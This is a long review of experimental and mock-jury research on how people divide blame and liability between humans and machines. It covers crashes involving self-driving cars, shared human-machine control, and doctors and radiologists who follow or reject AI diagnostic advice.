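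The researchers then predicted that people would be more lenient toward a machine that obeyed the law, because they expect computers to follow rules. In the third experiment, 171 people read about vehicles that stayed behind the double line and either braked or waited, sometimes with bad results. Participants still blamed the machine more than the human. A manufacturer therefore can't count on avoiding the extra blame by programming its cars to follow every rule.

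In absolute terms, blame for the vehicle was often low. In the experiment on legal maneuvers, its average was mostly below the midpoint of the scale, and in emergencies participants put more blame on whoever had created the danger, such as the pedestrian who stepped out. The division of blame matters under comparative fault. In the 2023 experiment, participants put less blame on some of the others involved, including the bus driver, when a machine was driving, but not on the pedestrians crossing in front of the bus. If jurors did the same, a machine's extra share of fault might come partly from another defendant's share, without changing the injured person's compensation.

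Not every study finds an asymmetry. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people on interactions between humans and autonomous machines. In the first two, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. This may be consistent with the driving studies if people rely on their ideas about machines when it is unclear whether anyone did wrong. That explanation would fit the inconclusive result for Franklin's simple situations, but not the double-line experiment, where the machine plainly broke the law and still received more blame than a human who did the same.

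### Crashes that somebody else caused

The most troubling results for manufacturers concern crashes in which the self-driving car did nothing wrong. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people would still hold the car's maker liable. PAVE, a coalition that promotes public understanding of automated vehicles, summarizes the work in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023).

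Suppose a driverless taxi is waiting at a red light and a speeding truck hits it from behind. Neither the passenger nor the taxi caused the crash. According to PAVE, people focus on the passenger's lack of control. They spontaneously imagine the same crash with the passenger driving, and assume that he or she would have done something to prevent it, perhaps by spotting the truck in the mirror and pulling away. They conclude that the technology stopped the passenger from acting in his or her own interests, and they judge the self-driving car's maker more liable than either the maker or the driver of an ordinary car in the same position.

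This is the "if only" thinking that Prentice and Koehler described, and here it favors human drivers. People picture an alert driver with time to act, although a real driver might have been looking at a phone or had no room to steer away.

Other experiments had similar results. Chu and colleagues describe work by César Hidalgo and others, who asked Americans about cars in unlucky situations, including a falling tree and a pedestrian or dog running into the road. Between 150 and 200 people judged each kind of driver. They rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human's, and held the car more responsible. They also rated its action as more intentional, which is hard to explain in a case like the falling tree. In the supermarket story, too, the danger began when somebody else changed lanes.

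Such crashes may make up much of the serious litigation. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reported in 2026 that driverless Waymos had been involved in crashes that caused two deaths and one injury that police classed as serious. According to the article, the Waymo was not at fault in any of them. In one, a person driving at about 98 mph in downtown San Francisco set off a seven-car chain reaction.

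A plaintiff's lawyer could blame the self-driving car without asking jurors to ignore the law. Marchant and Bazzi note that in almost any crash it may be possible to argue that the car should have detected the danger and avoided it. The manufacturer could reply with a reconstruction showing that no human driver would have had time to react. This would address the comparison jurors apparently make, but it would not rebut an argument that a better sensor would have given the car time.

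Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, describes the argument that counting only at-fault crashes removes an incentive to avoid crashes that other people cause. Careful human drivers avoid many of these, and a company that never had to pay for them would have less reason to teach its cars to do the same. This argument supports holding a company liable when its car could have avoided the crash at reasonable cost, but not holding it liable because an imaginary driver with better reflexes than real drivers have would have avoided it.

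### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

In a survey published in 2019, Liu, Run Yang and Xu found that people want driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. They asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving cars and some for human-driven ones, and derived this multiple by comparing the levels that were equally acceptable.

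Franklin and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that people want self-driving cars to be "multiple orders of magnitude safer". That phrase fits the stricter of the survey's two thresholds. People would tolerate a risk four to five times lower than the current one, but the risk had to be about a hundred times lower before half of them would readily accept it. If human drivers killed 12 people per billion miles, to use an invented figure, the public would tolerate self-driving cars that killed about 2.4 to 3, but would be comfortable only at about 0.12. A fleet that killed one person per billion miles would be 12 times as safe as human drivers but would still fall far short of the stricter standard.

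These demands concern whole fleets rather than the single crash a jury considers, but they may still influence how a juror applies the consumer-expectation test. If they do, a safety record that satisfied regulators would be a weaker defense than a manufacturer might hope.

### Names, voices and choices between victims

Companies can change how human a car seems more easily than they can change its safety record. In 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley published an experiment in which some people rode in a simulated self-driving car and others rode in the same car with a name ("Iris"), a gender and a human voice. Both groups then had a crash caused by another vehicle. Those riding with Iris trusted the car more and blamed it less.

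If blame requires a mind, a more humanlike car should have attracted more blame. Perhaps the voice mainly made the car seem competent, and people gave a competent driver the benefit of the doubt when somebody else was at fault. If so, the effect might disappear in a crash that was clearly the car's error. The people assigning blame had also been the car's passengers and had spent time with Iris, unlike an injured pedestrian or a juror.

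Evidence from outside driving is less encouraging for designers. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* compared a human adviser with an AI adviser described in either human or mechanical terms. The description made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, and they blamed the human adviser less than the AI.

In other experiments, the driver must choose whom to harm, for instance by swerving into one person to save several. Bertram Malle and colleagues reported in 2015 that people were more likely to expect a robot than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many. In later experiments on road accidents, *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that people generally judged human drivers' choices as more morally permissible than those of autonomous vehicles. It suggests that people can more easily imagine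 facing the conflict as a human driver than as a machine. These dilemmas offer little evidence about ordinary lawsuits, where the usual complaint is that a car failed to stop.

### The size of the gap, and whether it will fade

The driving experiments give broadly similar estimates. In this table, a positive number means people blamed the machine more. Figures marked "about" are estimated from the published test statistics.

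| Study | Participants | What happened | Gap in blame (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Du, reanalyzed by Chu and colleagues | 325 | A partly automated car killed a pedestrian | 0.27 |
| Franklin and colleagues, first study | 198 | Simple and complex situations | about 0.35 |
| Franklin and colleagues, second study | 317 | Simple, complex and unfamiliar situations | about 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 206 | Five sudden dangers | about 0.4 |
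| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | the same 206 | Bus passengers crossing | about −0.35 |
| Chu and colleagues, new story | 259 | A swerve killed a pedestrian | 0.59 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 129 | Legal crossing of the center line | about 0.35, just short of significance |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 152 | Illegal crossing | about 0.35 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 171 | Staying in lane | about 0.4 |

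With a typical gap of 0.35, someone judging the machine would give a higher rating than someone judging the human driver about 60 percent of the time. The gap is probably smaller for a single story, because the Franklin and Zhang figures combine each person's ratings of several stories, which reduces noise. The largest gap comes from the supermarket experiment, where the question about the machine also named its manufacturer. The gap persists without that wording, so hostility to manufacturers cannot explain all of it.

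Franklin and colleagues argue that even a small difference could grow as people read slanted news coverage and influence one another, but they did not test this. Blame ratings also don't translate directly into money. A half-point difference might not change a verdict, or it might move a plaintiff across the cut-off for compensation that many states apply.

In the 2023 experiment, participants blamed the machine more than the human driver when the incident caused damage or injury, but not after a near miss. Courts mostly hear cases involving harm, where this gap would be largest. However, the 2026 experiments did not find that the gap depended on the outcome in this way.

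Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the gap shrinks as people get used to robotaxis. The closest evidence is about attitudes, and it is inconsistent. In both sets of experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people's prior trust in self-driving cars and willingness to use them had almost no relation to how much they blamed one after a crash. Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted the cars more blamed them slightly more, as if they had been let down. De Freitas and colleagues found that people who distrusted the cars were more likely to hold the maker liable for a crash it had not caused. Only the last result gives companies some reason to hope that familiarity will help, if it also brings trust.

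The 2026 results resemble those from 2021 and 2023, but they provide little evidence about the effect of familiarity because the participants lived in the UK, where few people had ever ridden in a driverless taxi. A better test would compare responses to the same stories from people in Phoenix or San Francisco and people in similar cities without driverless taxis, or from the same people before and after the taxis arrive. The stories should include crashes the car caused and crashes it did not, since familiarity could affect judgments of the two differently.

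## Experiments in which a human and a machine share control

When a partly automated car kills a pedestrian and both the machine and the person at the wheel could have prevented it, people in experiments tend to blame the person more. In most experiments comparing a human driving alone with a machine driving alone, people blamed the machine more. Gemma Read and co-authors point out that the law mostly holds drivers responsible because they broke traffic rules, an approach that doesn't fit people who have little or no control over the vehicle.

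### One drives and the other supervises

The main evidence comes from *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). In most of the study's stories, a car has a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who monitors the first and should step in if something goes wrong. A human or a machine can fill either role. Tesla's Autopilot resembles the arrangement in which a machine drives and a human supervises. Toyota's Guardian, which can take over from a human driver in an emergency, resembles the reverse.

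The researchers combined these cars with two kinds of mistake. In a "bad intervention", the driver is on a safe course, but the supervisor takes over and steers into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian, and the supervisor fails to swerve into the next lane. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how blameworthy the driver and the supervisor each were and how far each had caused the death. The figures below average the two ratings. Unlike a jury's percentages of fault, the driver's and supervisor's figures don't have to add up to 100.

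After a bad intervention, only the supervisor has made a mistake. In the first study, with 786 Americans, the supervisor scored about 83 and the driver about 19. Whether the machine was the supervisor or the driver made no reliable difference. This resembles the finding by Meier and colleagues that people blame whoever broke a norm.

After a missed intervention, the human and the machine have both made a mistake, and people blamed the machine less. The second study also included a car with no human driver as a baseline. The human averages in this table are calculated from a regression in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft of the paper.

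| Who controlled the car | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 | – |
| Machine drove, human supervised | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Human drove, machine supervised | 48.5 | 72.8 |

The human's score hardly depended on who was driving. The machine's score fell by 16 points when a human supervised it and by 27 when it supervised a human. The machine's role mattered less in the first study, where it scored 57.2 as driver and 53.4 as supervisor.

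Part of this reduction would probably occur with any second agent, human or machine. The first study included a car with one machine driving and another supervising, and those machines received an average blame rating of 68. A rough comparison across the two studies suggests that adding a second machine lowered the driving machine's blame by about 8 points, and replacing that second machine with a human lowered it by another 11.

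Awad and colleagues found little evidence that people excuse a machine because they expect less of it. Participants rated human and machine drivers as similarly competent, both in a study that asked before they read about the crash and in another that asked afterwards. The published paper does not settle why people excuse the machine. In its account of the work, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development notes that people generally attribute events to other people rather than to chance or the environment.

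### Why the gap shrinks

In all five studies, the human received more blame than the machine after a missed intervention, but the size of the difference varied widely.

| Study | Date | Participants in the comparison | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2017 | 786 | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 | May 2017 | 382 | Plain description | 17.5 |
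| 3 | November 2016 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | January 2019 | 375 | Imitation news story | 10.7 |
| 5 | March 2019 | 2,000 | The same news story | 2.6 |

Awad and Levine treat the later studies as replications and do not discuss the fall, but their methods suggest some reasons for it. In the third study, the car could avoid five pedestrians only by swerving into one who had been in no danger. Awad and Levine acknowledge that refusing to swerve is not obviously a mistake there. Blame was low for everyone, which left less room for a difference. The 2018 draft, which also included responses from people asked about the car's programmer, reported a gap of 2.3 points and counted it as no effect.

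The fourth study again used a clear mistake, but each participant read a single realistic news item and answered only about blame. In the earlier studies, every participant read about both a bad intervention and a missed one, and also answered about causation. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap from 17 points to 11.

The last drop, to 2.6, is easier to trace, because the fourth and fifth studies used the same materials but drew on different groups of people. Participants in the first four studies came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. For the fifth, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample. In the first three studies, the median age was 32 or 33 and more than half of participants had a bachelor's degree. In the fifth, the median age was 49 and 30 percent had one. The wording is unlikely to explain the drop,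 since the materials were the same, and so is a change in public opinion, since the two studies took place two months apart. Chance is also unlikely, since the margins of error run from about 6 to 15 points in the fourth study and from 1 to 4 in the fifth.

A jury pool resembles the YouGov sample more than the Mechanical Turk sample, so 2.6 points is probably the better guide to what jurors would think. That weakens the paper's main warning that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers and that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. The authors compare the situation with the years before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on drivers and carmakers had little reason to make crashes survivable.

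However, the fifth study included only cars with shared control. Its representative sample blamed the human and the machine almost equally, but the study cannot show whether the machine would have received more blame if no human had been there. That comparison matters more to a company deciding whether to keep a human in the car, and only the Mechanical Turk studies included it.

### After a handoff

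In the missed-intervention stories, both the human and the machine could have acted at the moment of the crash. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2021) tested how people assign fault when the machine instead gives up control shortly before the crash. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service each read sixteen short reports of accidents in which an AI that had been driving told the human to take over, and the car then crashed. The reports varied in how long the AI had been driving, how often it usually handed over control, how difficult the conditions were and how long the human had been in control.

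Participants answered on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), and the average was 12.5. Avery then asked a second group of thirty about the AI's developers instead of the AI, and a third group about the company that made it. Those groups averaged 12.5 and 15.4, so the change made almost no difference.

Avery calls this "fumble bias" and argues that the human gets most of the blame even when the handoff has left them almost no chance of doing well. There is good evidence that handoffs are hard, because people who supervise a machine stop paying attention, trust it too much and lose practice, so they are slow to regain proper control. But in half of the sixteen reports, the human had been driving for at least ten minutes before the crash. Blaming the driver in those cases looks less like a bias than like the ordinary judgment that whoever made the mistake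 is at fault.

The fairest test is a report in which the AI has been driving for hours when heavy rain blocks its cameras. It hands control to the human, and the car crashes "just moments later". The averages rose to 27 for the AI, 36 for its developers and 33 for the company, compared with between 3 and 8 when the human had driven for an hour and then hit another car while changing lanes. Participants made allowances for the bad handoff, but they still put more of the fault on the driver, who had almost no time to react.

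Jurors also don't read about sixteen accidents in a row. When Avery gave 35 other people one report each, the average rose from 12.5 to 24.5. These participants also answered separate questions about proximate cause, legal liability and several related ideas, and the averages for these questions all fell between 23 and 29, with no significant differences. Jurors may treat the law's separate questions as one question about who was at fault, although a sample of 35 could easily miss a modest difference.

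### A biased bail decision

None of the driving reports described one human handing over to another, such as a tired driver waking a passenger to take the wheel, so it is impossible to tell whether people judge harshly only those who take over from machines or anyone who takes over. Avery made this comparison in a different setting with 130 new participants, half of whom read about a machine and half about a human expert.

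In this story, an adviser helps a judge set bail for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery. The adviser rates him a high risk and recommends $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agrees. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. Researchers later conclude that racial bias may have influenced the decision. Both versions of the story call the adviser a "true expert" and say that the judge is ultimately responsible but rarely departs from the advice.

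On the same kind of scale, where lower numbers put more fault on the judge, the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human. The second figure is not reliably different from 50, which would be an equal split. So participants put more of the fault on the judge for following a machine than for following a person, though the effect was much weaker than in the driving reports. The effect disappeared in a later experiment that explained to participants how hard it is to catch a machine's mistakes.

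Avery's explanation is that people look for someone who can be morally responsible. Participants rated how far each party had the moral capacity the task required, and the judge averaged 63, the human expert 50 and the AI 18. Participants also tended to assign more fault to the parties they rated as more morally capable. This fits the theory that blame requires a mind, but the relationship was weak. An extra ten points of moral capacity went with only about one extra point of fault, so the 32-point difference between the AI and the human expert would account for less than four points of fault. This is also only a correlation, and participants might have decided who was at fault first and then rated moral capacity to match.

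### Telling the driver to keep watch

Manufacturers often tell drivers to keep watching the road, and psychologists at the University of Nevada, Reno, tested whether this instruction affects blame. In the spring of 2020 they ran two experiments, with 310 and 260 people, based on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. One group read that the person at the wheel had to oversee the car, a second read that no oversight was necessary, and a third read nothing about oversight. A fourth group read that the AI was switched off.

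Participants in both experiments held the driver more responsible than the company, whatever the driver's instructions. In the second experiment, average blame for the driver was 66 when the AI was off and still 51 when participants were told that the driver had no duty to supervise it.

Requiring human oversight did not reduce the company's blame, which averaged 58 when oversight was required, 54 when the story did not mention it and 55 when it was not required, compared with 34 when the AI was off. Awad and Levine, by contrast, found that blame fell when they added a human supervisor, but the Nevada stories always had someone at the wheel. Perhaps a human's presence lowers blame for the machine, and a formal duty to keep watch makes little further difference.

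The ability to step in may also affect blame. In 2019, Ryan McManus and Abraham Rutchick reported that people blamed the owner of a self-driving car with an override switch about as much as someone driving an ordinary car. They blamed the owner more if he had used the switch.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known account of why people blame the human, and it predates most of this evidence. The name comes from the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

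One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so it disconnected and left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. The plane was high enough to recover, but the pilots did not understand what was happening, and it hit the water about four minutes after the tubes froze.

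The design of the plane made the pilots' task harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. The official French investigation described a combination of causes, including poor training and the way the plane's systems gave feedback, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

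Elish finds a similar pattern in coverage of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators needed to know the level of cooling water and no instrument in the control room showed it directly. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public.

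These cases were selected, and the evidence about them is mostly press coverage, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. It is also hard to tell from them whether the blame was fair. The pilots, for example, did make a basic error, and a crew that had reacted calmly would probably have saved the plane.

The experiments support part of the idea. Having a human in the car reduces blame for the machine, at least among people recruited online. Participants put most of the fault on a driver who had only moments to take over. In the stories by Awad and colleagues, participants gave some blame even to the passenger of a fully automated car, who had no control over it.

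But the human takes much less of the blame than the crumple zone metaphor suggests. The machine's score with a human supervising was still almost four-fifths of its score when it acted alone. Participants also gave some weight to what the human and the machine could each have done. When a machine wrongly overrode a human who was driving safely, they blamed the machine. The Therac-25 case is similar. A technician had entered incorrect commands before each overdose, but the cause turned out to be a software error. Operators seem to take blame for a machine's failure mainly when their own mistake looks like a cause of the harm, even if the mistake was understandable.

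Elish says that blaming the operator protects the technological system. Avery doubts that this explains the experimental results, because ordinary participants have no reason to protect an imaginary car company. A real manufacturer does have a reason, and can encourage the public to blame the driver, but people seem inclined to do so anyway.

### How both patterns can be true

A machine can get more blame than a human when each drives alone, yet less when they share a car. Awad and Levine's participants rated a machine's blame at 75.6 when it was alone and 59.5 when a human was supervising it. Suppose they would have given a lone human driver 70, an invented figure. The machine would then get about 6 points more than the human when each drove alone and about 10 points less when they shared a car. This reversal wouldn't require anyone to change their opinion of machines, because the machine's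 blame falls when someone else is available to take some of it, while the human's stays about the same.

The theory that blame requires a mind would explain why people blame a machine less when a human supervises it, since the human is easier to hold answerable. In an experiment with 2,647 people, participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers when they had no details of the accident, so many people seem to suspect the machine at first. They may shift their suspicion once they learn that a human also failed to act.

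"If only" thinking could produce the same reversal. When a human really was at the wheel and did not brake, the thought that an alert driver would have braked becomes a criticism of that driver. This would also explain why people judge a driver who has just taken over so harshly, since they may compare the driver with an imaginary one who was paying attention all along. No experiment has yet tested whether people reason this way, and the theory about minds would predict much the same results.

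A manufacturer's liability may depend more on whether a human shares the blame than on which of the two gets more of it. Suppose a pedestrian who did nothing wrong has losses of $1 million, and the jury divides fault in proportion to blame ratings. If the machine was operating alone, its maker pays the whole amount. If a human was supervising, the machine's share of the fault would be about 46 percent based on Awad and Levine's second study, and just under half based on the nationally representative study. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker would save more than $500,000 either way, even though the representative sample blamed the human only slightly more than the machine.

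## Mock-jury studies of doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Most medical AI systems advise a doctor, who makes the final decision. If the patient is harmed, jurors may have to decide whether the doctor was right to follow or reject the advice. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen predicted that, because American malpractice law favors standard care, doctors who followed an AI system's advice to do something unusual would take on a greater risk of liability. Doctors who expected this would have reason to accept the advice only when it matched what they would have done anyway, and patients would lose much of the benefit of personalized treatment.

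Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the prediction on 2,000 American adults. They used an ovarian-cancer story written by Price and his co-authors, which Tacconelli and colleagues later reused. The AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and either choice harms the patient. Participants rated reasonableness on a seven-point scale, where a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

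### Four models of how jurors decide

The researchers compared four models of how jurors judge doctors. Jurors might favor doctors who follow the AI, whatever it recommends. They might favor doctors who give standard care, which Price and his co-authors understood current law to require. They might weigh both factors. Or they might defer to the doctor's judgment, in which case all four versions of the scenario should get similar ratings.

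Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults. The table shows each model's predictions, followed by the average ratings from the two American samples.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Follow the AI | Follow standard care | Follow both | Defer to the doctor | 2020 rating | 2023 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | High | High | Highest | Same | 5.77 | 5.45 |
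| Standard dose, rejected | Low | Low | Lowest | Same | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | High | Low | Middle | Same | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Low | High | Middle | Same | 4.55 | 5.03 |

Neither the 2020 sample nor the 2023 sample showed the penalty for following unusual advice that Price and his co-authors predicted. Such a penalty would have made rejecting the advice safer for a doctor. In 2020, participants rated rejecting it as less reasonable than accepting it. In 2023, the two ratings were too close to tell apart.

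Both sets of ratings fit the "follow both" model best. In 2023, a doctor scored 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had advised against it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.29 points. In 2020, the differences were 1.22 points for the AI's recommendation and 0.68 for standard care. So American participants gave more weight to what the AI recommended than to what doctors normally do.

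Most participants seem to have considered both the AI's advice and standard care. The averages could have been the same if some jurors cared only about the advice and others only about standard care, but then the ratings should have formed two clusters when the factors conflicted, and Tobia and colleagues found only one. When asked directly, 77 percent of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint of the scale. A split among jurors would make real juries less predictable, since the verdict would depend on which kind of juror was in the majority.

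The replication found the same pattern in 2023, but the effects were much smaller. Rejecting standard advice lowered a doctor's rating by 1.90 points in 2020 and by 0.71 in 2023. People may have changed their minds about AI in between, but the samples also came from different survey companies, and both studies excluded many participants. Tobia and colleagues dropped 693 people who failed comprehension checks, which left 401 in the largest group and 284 in the smallest. Uneven losses like these can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, although the results were similar when the researchers included everyone. The replication excluded nearly half of its American participants for not finishing or not paying attention.

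### What "equivalent" means here

Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting unusual advice as "statistically equivalent". An ordinary statistical test cannot establish this, because a study with too few participants may miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to treat as unimportant. They then run two tests, one for each direction, to rule out a difference larger than the margin. If both succeed, they call the results equivalent.

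The result of an equivalence test depends on its margin, and both studies used a wide one, half a standard deviation. In the American replication, that was about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. This is larger than the study's main finding, that doctors were rated 0.71 points lower for rejecting standard advice. In the 2020 data, participants rated accepting unusual advice 0.54 points higher than rejecting it. That difference was statistically significant, and it also passed the equivalence test. A real difference can fall inside a wide margin, so passing the test shows only that the ratings were not very different.

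In the American replication, plausible differences ranged from about 0.1 points in favor of rejecting unusual advice to 0.36 points in favor of accepting it. Any penalty jurors impose on doctors for following unusual advice in a case like this one is therefore probably tiny.

### German doctors and the German public

German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. On average, these doctors rated the decisions about two-thirds of a point more reasonable than the American public did. They too thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice (6.03) than to reject it (5.31). Unlike the Americans, they rated accepting unusual advice about as reasonable as accepting standard advice.

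Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the "follow both" model best describes the doctors' answers, but the evidence is thin because "follow the AI" fits them about as well. The plausible difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice ranged from 0.12 points in favor of rejecting to 0.67 in favor of accepting, barely within the margin. A larger sample might show that German doctors clearly prefer colleagues who follow the AI even when its advice is unusual.

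A separate sample of 1,358 German adults makes it less likely that the doctors' answers reflect a national attitude. These adults rated accepting standard advice at 5.24 and rejecting it at 4.73, and accepting unusual advice at 4.80 and rejecting it at 4.94. They gave somewhat more weight to standard care than to the AI's recommendation, the reverse of the American pattern. Doctors at teaching hospitals may be more used to AI tools, and they may not be typical of the specialists whom courts appoint.

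Participants in all three samples judged only one story, and its outcome may have made the AI look good. Whenever the doctor rejected the AI's advice, what the doctor did instead harmed the patient, so the advice seemed right. Doctors do not get sued for rejecting bad advice and sparing a patient harm, so jurors rarely hear about such cases.

The experiments also had no version without AI. They show that a doctor who receives standard advice is better off accepting it, but not whether that doctor would have been safer with no AI at all. If a doctor who gave the standard dose without consulting a computer would have scored 6, every American doctor in the table was worse off for having the system, including those who followed its advice. If the score would have been 4.5, nearly all of them were better off. Tobia and colleagues therefore warn hospitals not to treat the results as a reason to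 avoid such systems.

### Older experiments on computer aids

Psychologists had made that comparison years earlier with simpler diagnostic aids. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories in which a doctor made a harmful error. Participants faulted doctors who had agreed with a computer aid, or had followed it against their own opinion, less than doctors who had used no aid. They faulted doctors who had defied the aid about as much as those who had used none. These results suggest that using an aid could help a doctor's defense and was unlikely to hurt it.

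Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, used a more realistic method, mailing a DVD of a malpractice trial to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. The trial concerned a patient with possible appendicitis, and the diagnostic aid was the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results. Jurors were equally likely to find the care adequate whether or not the doctor had used the aid. But among jurors who found the care inadequate, those who saw a doctor defy the aid wanted a harsher punishment than those who saw a doctor follow it.

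Arkes, Shaffer and Medow apparently described the same experiment in an earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006). They reported that 655 of the 1,000 people returned usable answers, and that jurors were more likely to find the care inadequate when the doctor ignored a score that pointed to appendicitis. The journal article reports no such effect on verdicts. The finding about punishment appears in both, so it is safer to rely on.

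Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, found that participants did not rate a doctor lower for failing to consult an available aid, even when they knew that the aid was more accurate than the doctor. However, they gave lower ratings to a doctor who skipped the aid out of distrust than to one who skipped it because the answer already seemed obvious. They also gave low ratings to a doctor who consulted the aid and then ignored it. If jurors react the same way, a doctor who expects to disagree with the aid has some reason not to consult it.

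### When the AI sees what the radiologist missed

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, often cannot avoid seeing the AI's opinion, because the software marks suspicious scans automatically. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how the AI's opinion affects jurors, and included a version without AI, in *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists* (2025). They gave 652 American adults a story about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 others a story about one who missed lung cancer. Participants answered one question, quoted by Cheng and Shroff in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025): "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the patient or the patient's family.

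The AI also missed the problem in some versions and caught it in others. Some participants learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage who sided against the radiologist in each version.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed it | 50.0 | 63.5 |
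| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| AI caught it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| AI caught it, error rate given | 48.8 | 73.1 |

When the AI had caught a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. In the cancer case, it was more than 13 points higher. When the AI had also missed the problem, slightly fewer jurors sided against the radiologist than when there was no AI, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This last result resembles the driving experiments by Awad and colleagues, in which the machine's role hardly affected how much people blamed the human.

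Pezzo and Pezzo had found nearly the opposite. Doctors who agreed with an aid got some protection, and those who defied it were not found more at fault. Jurors may expect more from AI today than from the diagnostic aids of 2006. The task may also matter, because diagnosis involves judgment and a doctor can explain why the computer's suggestion seemed wrong, whereas a brain bleed is visible on the scan once someone points to it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality that the jurors can see for themselves. The AI's mark makes this even harder because it shows that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

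The extra blame may be fair. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had more reason to look again than one who received no warning, and may well have been more careless. But the experiment did not test how jurors react when a human colleague spots the bleed. If they would blame a radiologist just as much for dismissing a colleague's warning, the extra blame comes from ignoring a second opinion and has little to do with AI.

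### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The study used two error rates. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's warnings that are false alarms. Participants who read that the AI had caught the problem learned that this rate was 50 percent. The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI passes as clear that contain a problem. Participants who read that the AI had missed the problem learned that this rate was 1 percent.

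In the brain-bleed story, telling jurors about the AI's false alarms cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, which erased the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Telling them that the AI rarely missed anything cut the share from 50 to 34 percent. In the cancer story, the reductions were only about 6 and 7 points. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance, so a defense lawyer cannot count on error rates to help in every case.

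Bernstein thinks the figures help because people tend to assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", as he put it in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). That would explain why a 50 percent false-alarm rate helps, but it fits the 1 percent figure less well, because that figure makes the AI sound very good. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the AI misses many more bleeds. The radiologist should benefit at least as much if the figures work by reminding participants that AI is imperfect, but less if participants use them to judge how hard the bleed was to see.

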